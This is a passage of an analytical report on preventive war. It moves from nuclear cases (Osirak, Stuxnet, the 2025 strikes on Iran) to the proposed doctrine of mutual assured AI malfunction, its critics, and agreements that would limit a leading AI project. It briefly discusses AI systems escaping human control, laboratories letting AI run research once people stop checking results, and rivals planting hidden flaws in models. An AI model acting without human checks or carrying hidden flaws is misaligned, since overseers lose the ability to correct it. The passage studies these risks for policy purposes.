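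In Carnegie Council's *The Enduring False Promise of Preventive War, with Scott A. Silverstone* (2019), Silverstone argues that this is typical, and that in the vast majority of historical cases a state that attacks to avoid a future danger makes that danger worse by creating hostility and a desire for revenge. Libya hoped to bomb Dimona in reply to the Osirak raid but could not find a partner, and the missiles Iraq fired at Dimona in 1991 landed nowhere near it. Israel's attack on Syria in 2007 is an exception. It badly damaged an unfinished reactor, few leaders condemned it, and Syria bulldozed the remains to hide them from inspectors.

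### Iran's enrichment plants

Iran was the rising power in the next two cases. It had promised under the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons, and the IAEA inspected its declared sites. But its opponents suspected it wanted the ability to build a bomb quickly.

The first attack used Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. It made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant spin at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed nothing wrong. By common estimates, it broke about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges in 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced the machines, and the plant's total output of enriched uranium kept growing. The attack probably delayed Iran's programme by months, or by a year or two on generous estimates. The attackers suffered few consequences, as nobody died and neither country admitted responsibility.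 But the worm spread beyond the plant to computers around the world, where other governments and criminals could study it.

The second attack was an open war, which Israel began by bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, while the United States and Iran were still negotiating over the programme. On 22 June American bombers struck Natanz, the facilities at Isfahan and a plant buried under a mountain at Fordow. Hundreds of Iranians died, and Iranian missiles killed more than two dozen people in Israel. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay to the programme at a few months, but in July the Pentagon put it at one to two years. After the strikes, Iran suspended its cooperation with the IAEA, which could no longer confirm the whereabouts of more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

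That loss of sight is also harmful because, as in the earlier example, a government whose spies are less able to detect a programme may attack on weaker suspicion. Fuhrmann had warned more than a decade earlier that Iran would be harder to stop than Iraq or Syria, since an attacker would probably have to destroy facilities in half a dozen places. He also thought Iran might retaliate by closing the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes.

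### Data centres as targets

Iran's strikes on Amazon data centres during its conflict with the United States in March 2026 show that a state will bomb data centres, but they are poor evidence that states will attack because they fear future AI. The targets were regional centres for ordinary cloud services, far from the sites where American companies develop their most advanced models. Destroying them could hurt Amazon and the Gulf states that hosted them, but could hardly slow the leading AI projects.

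Iraq's repeated bombing of Iran's Bushehr nuclear power plant in the 1980s is a close parallel to the Amazon strikes. Fuhrmann describes the Bushehr raids as part of a wider campaign against Iran's economy and industry. According to Chicago Policy Review, Bas and Coe leave ongoing wars out of their theory because counting them would make preventive attacks look too common in peacetime. Counting the Amazon strikes as attacks on AI would likewise make such attacks look too common in peacetime.

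### How far the comparison applies to AI

In most of the nuclear cases, the attacker was ahead and feared that its target would catch up. The United States already had nuclear weapons when it considered attacking China and when it bombed Iran, and Israel is widely believed to have had them when it bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981. A rival that attacked the leading AI project would be in the opposite position. The record therefore supports Burdette and Demelash's finding that a state is more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly than to prevent one, and it contains few examples of a trailing state attacking the leader.

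The United States and China have the strongest AI projects, and nuclear weapons already protect both countries. Governments have thought about attacking nuclear-armed states, and the Soviet Union seriously considered striking China's nuclear facilities during the border crisis of 1969. But Fuhrmann describes no peacetime attack on the nuclear facilities of a state that had the bomb. The closest case is Iraq, which fired missiles at Dimona during a war. If the past is a guide, China or the United States would be far more willing to use something like Stuxnet against the other's laboratories than to bomb them.

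An attack on an AI project may achieve less than one on a reactor like Iraq's, because a company can keep spare copies of a trained model. Rivals may also have less reason to attack. *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe, 2011) argues that war is more likely when a state expects a shift in power to be large, probable and lasting. If rivals can soon steal or imitate a new AI system, the shift will not last, and they have less to gain from stopping it. States facing a rival's nuclear programme had no such quick way to catch up, though Soviet spies did shorten the American nuclear monopoly.

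Governments ran the weapons programmes, so an attacker knew whose power it was reducing and who might retaliate. A privately owned data centre has no close parallel in this history. It may belong to one company, hold another's models and serve customers in dozens of countries, including the attacker's own. This could make governments more reluctant to bomb it, but it could also tempt them to sabotage it if they thought the leading project's home government would treat the damage as a company's problem rather than an act of war.

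The record suggests that a peaceful purpose does little to protect a project from attack. Osirak was officially a civilian reactor under international safeguards, and a West German supplier was helping to build Bushehr to produce electricity. Iraq bombed Bushehr even though a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions specifically protects nuclear power plants from attack. Data centres have only the general protection that the laws of war give to civilian buildings. A rival could still fear an AI project that promised to cure diseases for everyone, because its machines, like these reactors, could also serve a military purpose.

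Promises by the stronger side have a poor record too. Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear weapons programme after the invasion of Iraq, hoping to end his country's isolation. In 2011 rebels with NATO's support overthrew and killed him. Debs notes that when an American official later cited Libya as a model for North Korea, Kim Jong Un had reason to be sceptical. Debs doubts, however, that such broken assurances cause wars by themselves. In his model, a state that cannot trust the other's future terms asks for more at the start. A rival in the AI race could respond to an inclusive pledge in the same way, by demanding chips, access to models or a share of control before the leader became dominant. Whether that would be enough depends on Powell's condition, since the leader can hand over only what it has now.

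## Mutual assured AI malfunction

Israel bombed Iraq's reactor and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants after those programmes had begun. A threat of attack would achieve more if it persuaded a state not to start one. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, proposed such a threat against AI projects in their paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. They called the result mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the Cold War.

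### The proposal

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect great powers to sabotage any rival project that comes close to superintelligence, because a state that alone had it could develop new weapons faster than others could counter them. A state that foresees the sabotage has less to gain from a bid for sole dominance and may not attempt one. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a shorter version of the argument published in TIME, urges the United States to make its own threat of sabotage clear.

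In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney could not tell whether mutual assured AI malfunction was a forecast or a recommendation. Delaney later concluded in a piece for IAPS that the paper proposing it defends both. It predicts that states will threaten each other's AI projects, and it advises governments to make that situation stable. The forecast could be right even if the advice is wrong, since states might sabotage each other without stability following.

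The response to a threatening project would begin with espionage, which intelligence services carry out anyway. A government could then secretly disrupt the training of the new model. If that failed, it could move to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis argues for going step by step because the state under attack then has several chances to back down, and the attacker may find that a mild measure is enough.

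*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) lists measures meant to keep this from turning into war. Governments would discuss which projects alarm them and what they would do about each. They would avoid protecting their own projects so heavily that others saw it as a bid for dominance. Inspections would gradually supplement spying. The original paper also suggests building data centres in rural areas, where an attack would kill fewer people. The simplest version of mutual assured AI malfunction needs no treaty, but Hendrycks and Khoja say the more stable ones include verification and enforcement.

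### Why the threat comes before the power

The proposal starts from the commitment problem. Hendrycks and Khoja write that Russia would find no comfort in an American assurance that a superintelligence was only for peaceful purposes. IAPS finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could do before gaining a superintelligence that would bind it afterwards, since international pressure would no longer work on it. But a rival that cannot control how the leader will use its power can still try to stop the leader from getting it. In Fearon's model, the rival would be holding down p2, the rising side's later chance of victory, so that the rival would not need a promise about what happens after the rise.

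MAIM also requires the leader to leave its project open to attack. An exposed data centre works rather like the chips held abroad that Patell and Guest suggested, because rivals can destroy something the leader values. This leverage lasts only while the project is unfinished, because a leader with a dominant system may be able to protect or replace the data centre. Rivals therefore have to use it before then.

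A pledge to serve all of humanity would not exempt a project from the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja worry both that a project's owners will misuse its AI and that the project will lose control of it, which would endanger even allies who trusted the owners completely. They therefore want states to direct the threat at fully autonomous AI research, whoever is using it and whatever they have promised.

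### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Under MAIM, a state could not safely finish an AI project that its rivals fear, whereas during the Cold War each side could possess nuclear weapons in peace as long as it did not fire them.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden act | Launching an attack | Making a bid for sole dominance through AI |
| Response | Retaliation after the attack | Sabotage before the project succeeds |
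| Main evidence of the act | Missiles in flight | Spying and, later, inspections |
| What the response has to do | Leave the attacker worse off | Stop the project or make it too costly |
| How long it must work | Indefinitely | Some years, until states can verify limits |

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the nuclear case. Let V be what a state would gain by disarming its enemy, π the chance that its first strike would do so, D the damage from retaliation if the strike failed, and I the upfront cost. A first strike pays only if

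V > [I + (1 − π)D]/π

With D at 100 and I at 5, a strike with a 90 per cent chance of success is worthwhile if V is above about 17. At 50 per cent, V must be above 110, and at 10 per cent, above 950. As long as each side can hide enough weapons to keep π small, neither has enough to gain from attacking, and both can safely wait.

The same paper finds no such restraint in a race to AGI. In its model, the first to succeed dominates the other completely, so the loser cannot retaliate. If the winner loses control of its AI, the loser suffers the resulting catastrophe too. Waiting is therefore dangerous for the side that is behind. This result depends on assuming complete dominance, which Fearon rejects. If its submarines could still destroy the leader's cities, the side that is behind would have an ordinary second-strike capability and could safely wait much longer than the model implies.

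In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr objects that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War. He says peace then rested on the fact that neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM would enforce its rules through first strikes. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference and call MAIM a form of preemption, similar to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, though by this report's definitions both are preventive. They think MAIM should not be judged by whether it meets the conditions for nuclear deterrence, which has itself survived strain on some of its assumptions.

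Proponents of mutual assured AI malfunction are right that sabotage can discourage a project even if its victim cannot strike back. But their example of Iran is also evidence against relying on threats of sabotage. Iran kept building enrichment plants despite years of threats against them, and the bombing left inspectors knowing less about its nuclear program than before.

### The threat and the promise behind it

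Patell and Guest recall the economist Thomas Schelling's point that deterrence needs a credible threat to act if the other side defies the demand and credible restraint if it complies. A state using MAIM has to convince the leader that it will attack a project that crosses the line, even at the risk of war. It also has to convince the leader that it will leave alone a project that stays behind the line, because a leader that expects sabotage either way may as well continue.

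A small calculation shows how the two commitments work together. Suppose dominance is worth 50 to the leader, while stopping short of the line and continuing with safer work is worth 10. Sabotage does the leader 20 units of harm and has a 60 per cent chance of stopping a bid for dominance. Let a be the chance of sabotage if the leader crosses the line and n the chance if it does not. Crossing is worth

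(1 − 0.6a) × 50 − 20a

and holding back is worth 10 − 20n.

| Chance of sabotage after crossing (a) | Chance of sabotage after holding back (n) | Value of crossing | Value of holding back | Leader's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 5 | 10 | Hold back |
| 50% | 0% | 25 | 10 | Cross |
| 90% | 50% | 5 | 0 | Cross |

When *a* is 90 per cent, the leader stops holding back once it believes the chance of unprovoked sabotage is above 25 per cent. Making the threat more frightening does not restrain a leader that expects to be sabotaged whether or not it holds back.

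A rival may find it harder to make a credible promise of restraint than a credible threat of attack. Sabotaging a leader that had complied with its demands would still help the rival catch up, and the leader could not easily tell who had done it. A government also cannot prove that it is not secretly interfering with someone's computers. Even if China kept its word, Russia might not, and an ordinary failure in a training run could look like sabotage by either. Inspectors admitted to a leader's data centres would learn things that were also useful for an attack. The new American and Chinese channel for reporting AI incidents might help to sort out some of these cases, but a denial sent through it could still be false.

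Exercises suggest that this restraint often breaks down. Abecassis reports that in two tabletop games about superintelligence, the teams playing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, which slowed both projects but did not stop them. Root's model of the race has the same outcome. Sabotage becomes an ongoing burden, and a leader has no reason to think that complying would end it.

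A rival might demand too much even if it kept its promise. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller argued in 2025 that a state which halted its AI development would lose about as much as one whose project was sabotaged, because both would lose the programme. In the calculation above, if holding back is worth nothing, the leader crosses the line even when a is 90 per cent and n is zero. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states would direct their threats at especially dangerous methods, so a leader could continue with safer ones. Sabotage would also force a determined leader to spend money on protection, and the leader's refusal to negotiate would show others what it intended. The threat of sabotage works best if the line leaves the leader plenty of valuable research, but a line that permits so much is also likely to be close to the danger.

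### What rivals can see

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that neither the United States nor China could follow the other's progress well enough to know when to act. Spies can count chips and photograph data centres, but a better algorithm may need neither more chips nor a larger building. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model it had developed far more cheaply than comparable American ones. Work on advanced AI is also spread across at least a dozen American laboratories and others in allied countries.

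Overestimating or underestimating a rival's AI progress could be disastrous. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary national cloud service and mistake it for a rush to build superintelligence. They might also miss a new model design that mattered far more. A state that feared sabotage would have reason to publish false information that made its AI look weaker. Spying also causes friction, because an agent who learns how advanced a rival's AI is may also learn how to build it.

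Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a rival has crossed the line. A government's spies raise the alarm in 90 per cent of cases when the rival has crossed it, and in 10 per cent of cases when the rival has not. Half of the alarms would then be false. A government that attacks whenever it sees more than a 20 per cent chance of danger, as in the earlier example, would attack after every alarm. If better intelligence cut the chance of an alarm when the rival has not crossed the line from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, about 83 per cent of alarms would be genuine.

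Hendrycks and Khoja reply that bad information makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also think that states can see more than the critics suppose, because the most advanced projects use enormous data centres that give off too much heat to hide easily underground, and because security at most laboratories is lax. The threat of sabotage would give states a reason to accept inspections they would otherwise refuse.

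Abecassis finds this last step circular. A state cannot credibly threaten to punish a violation it cannot detect, yet it needs that threat to get the inspections that would let it detect one. It could instead make a threat unrelated to AI until the other side accepted inspections, but he knows of no precedent, and governments tend to resist blackmail.

The reply works as a comparison with an unregulated race, which would be just as poorly observed. It is weaker as a defence of MAIM, because it relies on the kind of evidence that is least useful for judging how close a project is to the line. Heat from a building shows that a company is running a great many chips. A government could learn what they are for from a careless employee, but the company could tighten its security. Some of the advice IAPS derives for supporters of MAIM is awkward as a result, such as not pursuing the highest level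 of cybersecurity so that rivals can keep watching. The same weakness could let other thieves take the models, even though Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists.

### Where the line would be

Hendrycks and Khoja give "intelligence recursion" as an example of a red line. They define it as fully autonomous AI research and development, as distinct from AI-assisted research. In a post that Abecassis quotes, Hendrycks describes thousands of AI systems doing this work and estimates that it would take months, long enough for a rival to notice and disrupt it.

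Abecassis thinks the line is unclear and too close to the danger. A company can get closer to automating AI research without intending to, because a model that is better at ordinary programming will usually be better at AI research too. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they keep finding new abilities after training by adjusting the model or giving it better tools. Wildeford and Delaney expect the leader to exploit this ambiguity through "salami slicing", a series of steps each too small to justify an attack.

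Hendrycks and Khoja respond that deterrence does not need an exact line. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. Courts likewise enforce laws with inexact standards, such as "reasonable" behaviour. If talks fail to make a state's limits clear, its first mild acts of sabotage can show where they are.

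These examples are easier to judge than autonomous AI research. A national blackout is obvious, so an attacker knows it has done something extreme even if it was unsure of the exact limit. A court looks at what has already happened, hears both sides and can correct its mistakes on appeal. A government applying MAIM would have to recognise a gradual change inside a foreign company and act before the result appeared. A vague limit can still make a cautious leader stop early, but it will do less to restrain one that believes nobody will punish its next small step.

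Sabotage is also difficult to use as a message. A leader can learn where China's limits are only if it knows that China did the damage and which activity provoked it. To make its meaning clear, a government therefore has to give up some secrecy, and with it some protection from retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM would work even if the victim never found out who was responsible, since the risk of failure discourages it regardless. That is true of the threat to make a project fail, but not of sabotage meant to communicate a limit.

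Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Governments can observe both more easily than they can observe research. This would delay many of the benefits of advanced AI, because the threat would stop dangerous and harmless projects alike. By 2026 companies were also already running very large data centres, so rivals would have to make them give up something they had, which is usually harder than persuading them not to start.

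### Sabotage that only delays

Abecassis also doubts that sabotage could stop a project for long. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and return to an earlier saved version. Malware that damages hardware would have to work on different machines in different organisations, and operators could limit its spread by switching off the power. Even Stuxnet, which had a single well-understood target, left most of the Natanz plant's centrifuges working.

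The calculation above assumed that successful sabotage ended the leader's bid. Suppose instead that it delays the bid by two years, and that the leader values a gain next year at 90 per cent of the same gain now. Dominance two years late is still worth 40.5 to the leader. With *a* at 90 per cent, crossing the line is worth about 27, compared with 10 for holding back. The harm from sabotage would have to rise from 20 to about 39 to deter the leader, and an attack on the project alone may not cause that much.

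Abecassis distinguishes denial, which makes an act likely to fail, from punishment, which harms the actor even if the act succeeds. Denial tends to be more stable. But if sabotage cannot stop the leader from succeeding, a rival will have to threaten broader punishment, such as attacks on targets unconnected with AI, which would make MAIM a threat of general war.

Delay could still be enough if the rival used the time to catch up. In the same example, the threat works again if the two years give the rival at least a 77 per cent chance of catching up, which would remove the prize. IAPS notes that rebuilding in protected sites would take the United States time and money, which would help China catch up. A rival might also plant hidden flaws in American models, or claim to have done so, making the government unwilling to trust them with military tasks.

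Hendrycks and Khoja believe powerful states could block the supply chains for advanced AI hardware for months or years. They want MAIM to slow dangerous projects for some years, until governments agree on something more stable, and do not expect it to prevent superintelligence forever. By that standard a delay counts as success, provided the governments use it to negotiate. If both sides use it to rebuild in better-protected places, each later attack will be harder than the last.

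### Threatening a nuclear power

The United States has thousands of nuclear weapons, and Wildeford and Delaney point out that it could deter an attack on its data centres by threatening to retaliate. In its 2018 review of nuclear policy, the first Trump administration stated that the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. Chinese leaders might decide that risking nuclear war was worse than risking American dominance. If so, they would not carry out a threat to attack, and an American government that knew this would ignore the threat. IAPS adds that China has issued many "final warnings" that led to little action.

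Mazarr makes the same objection from the attacker's side. He writes that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Any power would hesitate to use them over a project that its owners described as medical research.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as governments understand what is at stake. In 1930, they say, most people would have found mutual assured destruction absurd. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr called the threat to sabotage another country's AI "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that those words apply instead to the bid for total dominance, and that stopping it would be self-defence. They also stress that a state would begin with minor measures and could show its determination as it went on.

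A government could probably make its threats to take the early steps believable. States already break into one another's networks and seldom suffer much for it. War over Taiwan would make threats of heavier attacks more believable, because the two countries would already be fighting. In peacetime, though, the steps a government is most likely to take are the least likely to stop a project, and a nuclear-armed victim can best deter the steps that might stop it. Hendrycks and Khoja's answer addresses these two problems separately. A gradual build-up shows resolve, but it does not make the last steps any less dangerous for the state that takes them.

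The leader can also deliberately make the threat of sabotage less believable. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States promises massive retaliation, protects its data centres and hides its progress. They consider this risky, but not obviously riskier than a version of MAIM that lacks clear red lines and agreed steps. It would also preserve the possibility of American dominance, which some in Washington would not want to give up.

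Delaney's later essay for IAPS estimates the probability of each step in the chain. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60 per cent chance that China would then attack effectively enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25 per cent. These are one analyst's judgements from 2025, but they show how a series of fairly likely steps can produce an unlikely outcome. A six-month delay would also be much shorter than the years that Hendrycks and Khoja hope to gain.

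### Striking too early or too late

Each month that a rival waits, it gets better information, but the leader makes more progress. Arnold fears that the choice between waiting and attacking would become a spiral. Each government would expect the other to attack if the other thought it was close to superintelligence, and would conclude that it had better attack first. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr similarly foresaw "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other in near paranoia.

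Part of the spiral does not follow, because destroying China's data centres would not stop Chinese hackers and missiles based elsewhere from attacking American ones. Two states afraid of AI sabotage are therefore not quite like Fearon's gunslingers, who can remove the danger of being shot by shooting first. The pressure to act early comes mainly from the other project's progress, since a rival will want to attack before the leader protects its data centres, spreads its models to new sites or finishes the project.

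Mazarr warns that whichever side reached superintelligence before an attack came could then prevent the attack. A threat intended to slow the leader might therefore lead it to do its most dangerous work quickly and in secret, where an accident would be harder to catch.

Analysts disagree about how much time a rival would have to respond. Abecassis takes seriously the possibility that AI could improve itself too fast for a rival to identify the process and act. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the time from fully autonomous research to superintelligence at months to years, which they think is plenty. They accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs could cause early or mistaken attacks, but attribute that danger to the race. Without options short of war, a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might lose hope of disrupting or copying the leading project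 and choose war.

The Russian example is a good argument for having options short of war, but it does not establish that announcing the threat makes war less likely. If a government would otherwise have bombed a data centre, an agreed series of smaller steps is an improvement. If it would otherwise have dismissed superintelligence as science fiction, officials who look for signs of a bid for dominance because the doctrine requires it may find some. Mazarr thinks governments are closer to the second case. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small advances, unevenly across fields, so that no single moment would offer absolute power or justify an attack.

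### Less time to react in 2026

Hendrycks and Khoja's distinction between AI that assists research and AI that carries it out has become harder to apply since they drew it. In Anthropic's tests, Claude now often chooses the next research step as well as a person would, and Rendall and colleagues suggest that AI's role in building AI may be an early stage of an intelligence explosion. But people still direct and check the work, so it is still permitted under Hendrycks and Khoja's definition.

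A laboratory that already uses AI for most of its research could cross the line by having people stop checking the results. This would not require a new building or an unusual order of chips, so satellite images would show no change, and a spy might find only new permissions on the company's computers. The remaining evidence would be inside the company, where a rival would have the most trouble finding it and the leader could most easily hide it.

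Faster research also leaves less time for a gradual response. Suppose the work between crossing the line and reaching superintelligence would take 24 months at the present pace. Suppose also that a rival needs four months to notice and decide, then three months for each step of sabotage, so that the leader has time to feel the effect and negotiate. The rival has time for six steps at the present pace, but only two if research becomes twice as fast. At four times the pace, the work takes six months and the rival cannot complete even one step. At ten times, the leader finishes before the rival decides.

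Experiments, chip production and construction would slow the leader down in practice, and some of those delays would be visible. But by this calculation, gradual escalation is the first part of MAIM to fail. A rival could still attack when research was four times as fast. It could not, however, start with a mild attack and wait for a response, which is how Hendrycks and Khoja hope to avoid both misunderstanding and war. It would have to start with a severe attack, or start before the leader had crossed the line and so break its promise to leave a compliant project alone.

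### What governments have said

MAIM can deter a government only if that government knows about it. Wildeford and Delaney noted in April 2025 that states did not yet operate on its principles, whereas both sides in the Cold War understood what a nuclear attack would bring. Mazarr's essay from early 2026 describes a similar situation. American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay there. Most reports on Chinese officials' views said they expected a gradual competition, in which using AI widely would matter as much as having the best model. Neither government seemed to be preparing to enforce a limit on the other.

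American statements since then have focused on winning. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his insistence that the United States will keep leading China and everyone else. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence. The CNAS report on preventive strikes is closer to MAIM in its methods, but its purpose was to stop China from getting AGI first, whereas MAIM would require the United States to accept the same limit for itself.

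Hendrycks and Khoja's reply of September 2025 appears to be the latest full statement of the proposal, and no revised version seems to have followed in 2026. Some of its critics now favour making AI projects and the rest of society harder to damage. Mazarr wants data centres hidden, dispersed and defended, and Frelinger and Mueller base their strategy on the resilience of American AI. If the United States took that advice, it would remove the vulnerability on which MAIM depends.

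## Agreements that would stop the power shift itself

A leading AI project that fears sabotage could offer to limit its own power if its rivals leave it alone. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why rising states do not always do this. Governments can limit their own power, for example by building fewer warships, but in Fearon's model the rising side can concede only shares of whatever is in dispute, and its strength grows regardless.

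In Chadefaux's model, two states divide a territory in each of two periods. They also divide a stock of military resources, and the shares they agree on in the first period determine each side's chance of winning a war in the second. The rising state can therefore hand over enough resources in the first period to keep the second-period odds acceptable to the declining state. The declining state does not have to trust a promise, because the rising state has already given up the strength it would need to break one. Chadefaux proves that war never happens in this model, however large or rapid the shift would otherwise have been.

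In the running example, the rising side does better by limiting its own rise. If its chance of victory is about to jump from 0.4 to 0.95, the declining side attacks, and the war is worth only 3.6 to the rising side. If the rising side holds its later chance to 0.44, the declining side accepts peace and the rising side gets 4.4.

Some governments have limited their own forces in this way. In the eighteenth century, the French minister Choiseul kept his navy at two-thirds the size of Britain's so as not to provoke an attack. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States agreed to destroy 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones, although it could have outbuilt every other country. Chadefaux suspects that such restraint is common but hard to see, because a state may never begin a build-up that it expects to cause a war.

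### Slowing down, sharing models and joint control

A leading AI project has several ways to limit its advantage.

| Measure | Effect on the power shift | What rivals have to confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing down | Slower, and smaller if rivals catch up | The leader's research has really slowed |
| Sharing models | Smaller at once | The leader has no better model in reserve |
| Joint control | Smaller while the joint body lasts | The body controls every powerful system |
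| Fixed shares of computing power | Slower, unless better methods make chips more productive | Where the chips are and what they run |

A slowdown requires less trust from the rival than a pledge about how the leader will behave once it is dominant, because the rival keeps its nuclear deterrent and its ability to sabotage the project while the slowdown lasts. If the leader speeds up again, the rival can respond much as it could have before, provided it notices in time. But the leader also keeps its researchers, chips and saved models, so it could restart quickly, whereas a navy that has scrapped its battleships needs years to replace them.

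The leader can share its model by giving the rival a copy and keeping the original, which makes the rival stronger without making the leader weaker. But the leader cannot take the copy back, and if it has more chips, it may soon pull ahead again. Sharing also means that another government could lose control of a powerful system.

Chadefaux's closest example of joint control is the European Coal and Steel Community of 1951. France, West Germany and their partners put two industries essential to war under a common High Authority. It could fine members but could not force them to obey. It could still give early warning, because a country that kept exceeding its limits would reveal that it was doing so deliberately. The arrangement also let the German economy grow, which made it easier to accept than the restrictions imposed after the First World War. But France was dealing with a defeated country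 that foreign troops still occupied, and a leader on the verge of dominance would have much less reason to agree.

### Why a leader might refuse to limit itself

Chadefaux gives several reasons why war could still happen. Some kinds of strength, such as a country's first nuclear weapon, cannot be given up in small amounts. The state must either keep the weapon and concede nothing, or give it up and perhaps become the one that fears attack. If superintelligence brought a sudden jump in power, the leader would face the same choice. States also cannot hand over experience or military skill, but Chadefaux thinks this matters less than it seems to, because skill wins wars only in combination with weapons and other material resources. By the same reasoning, an AI project could limit its power by limiting its chips, even though its researchers would keep their knowledge.

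A harder problem arises when the source of power is also a source of wealth. Fearon studied this case in a 1996 conference paper, *Bargaining over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, and found that war never occurs, because one side always keeps its demands small enough for the other to prefer granting them. Chadefaux shows that this result depends on both states caring equally about the future. A declining state that expects to lose a lot of power needs a large concession now, and an impatient rising state may refuse to make it.

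Suppose that by limiting its AI, the leading state would lose 10 units of benefit this year but gain 12 next year because peace was preserved. If its government values next year's gains at 90 per cent, they are worth 10.8 now and it accepts the limit, but at 70 per cent they are worth only 8.4 and it refuses. Chadefaux tentatively expects autocratic leaders to be more patient than democratic ones, which would make a rising democracy and a declining autocracy the most dangerous pair. The United States and a China that feared an American lead in AI would fit this description, but he warns that a government's patience is hard to measure.

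AI is a source of both wealth and power to an unusual degree, since the same model may be used to earn revenue, find medicines and help design weapons. Chadefaux doubts that China would reduce its economic growth just to reassure its neighbours, and the United States might be as unwilling to give up AI products.

A state that agrees to weaken itself to satisfy one rival also becomes weaker against other states, and in Chadefaux's three-state model this can make war a better choice than the agreement. An American slowdown that reassured China could help Russia or another competitor catch up. A company that slowed down alone would fall behind other companies in its own country.

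Domestic opponents may also resist such an agreement. In 1930 an assassin tried to kill Japan's prime minister, Hamaguchi, who had signed a naval treaty that many on the right and in the army considered treason. Even without violence, a new government might abandon limits its predecessor had accepted. The rival would then have to decide whether to attack before the leading side made up the time it had lost.

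### Inspections that help an attacker

Any of these agreements would tempt the parties to cheat, so each would want to inspect the other. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that the main obstacle to arms control is that inspections which reveal enough to prove a state is complying may also make that state easier to attack. If no method of inspection avoids this problem, governments may prefer to keep paying for an arms race.

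The condition for attack used earlier shows how inspections could provoke an attack. Suppose the rival sees a 50 per cent chance that the leader will become dominant and betray it, at a loss of 100. Attacking would bring the rival a certain loss of 20 and have a 30 per cent chance of success. It would save only 15 on average, so the rival waits. Inspectors then learn where every important data centre is, which raises the chance of success to 50 per cent. If they find nothing reassuring, an attack now saves 25 on average and the rival attacks. If their findings lower the rival's estimate of the chance of betrayal to 25 per cent, an attack saves only 12.5 and the rival keeps waiting. Once an attack has a 50 per cent chance of success, inspection protects the leader only if it lowers the estimated chance of betrayal to 40 per cent or less.

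Katzke and Futerman combine this argument with later work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Verification is easiest when the military version of a technology looks different from the civilian one and few other activities depend on the technology. Otherwise inspectors must look more closely, which exposes more secrets. General AI meets neither condition, so Vaynman and Volpe place it in a "dead zone" for arms control in their chapter of the Perry World House and RAND volume.

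Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be an exception. It would need the very largest data centres, which satellites can already see, and nothing in the economy would depend on it before it was finished. A government could keep its armed forces' everyday AI in other buildings, away from inspectors. They concede that this would change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or use far fewer chips. The distinction is already harder to draw than when they wrote in 2024. Anthropic now uses the models it sells to do much of its own research, so a forbidden project inside such a company could look like ordinary business.

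Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies, which would use watermarks, separate hardware or special safety protocols to make military AI easier to distinguish from civilian AI. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, including government contracts and access to markets closed to non-members. Such a cartel could help inspectors recognise an AI weapon. It would be less useful against a civilian model that was speeding up AI research, which may be where a leader's advantage starts to grow.

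Using chips to enforce an agreement could reveal less about each side's work than inspections do. Governments could use the secure processors that Aarne and Petrie propose to limit how much computing power each side used for training, while keeping most of that side's work private. The limits could preserve a balance of power, much as the Washington treaty did by fixing the relative sizes of battle fleets. But equal numbers of chips do not guarantee equal power, since the side with better methods would get more from each chip. The side with the smaller share might also come to resent the arrangement. Japan, which had accepted a smaller fleet than Britain or the United States, gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving the treaty.

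### Whether states would want to keep a moratorium

Even if states could verify an agreement well enough, they would still need to prefer keeping it to cheating. Advocates of racing often describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma, because in their account a state races only if it expects the other to race.

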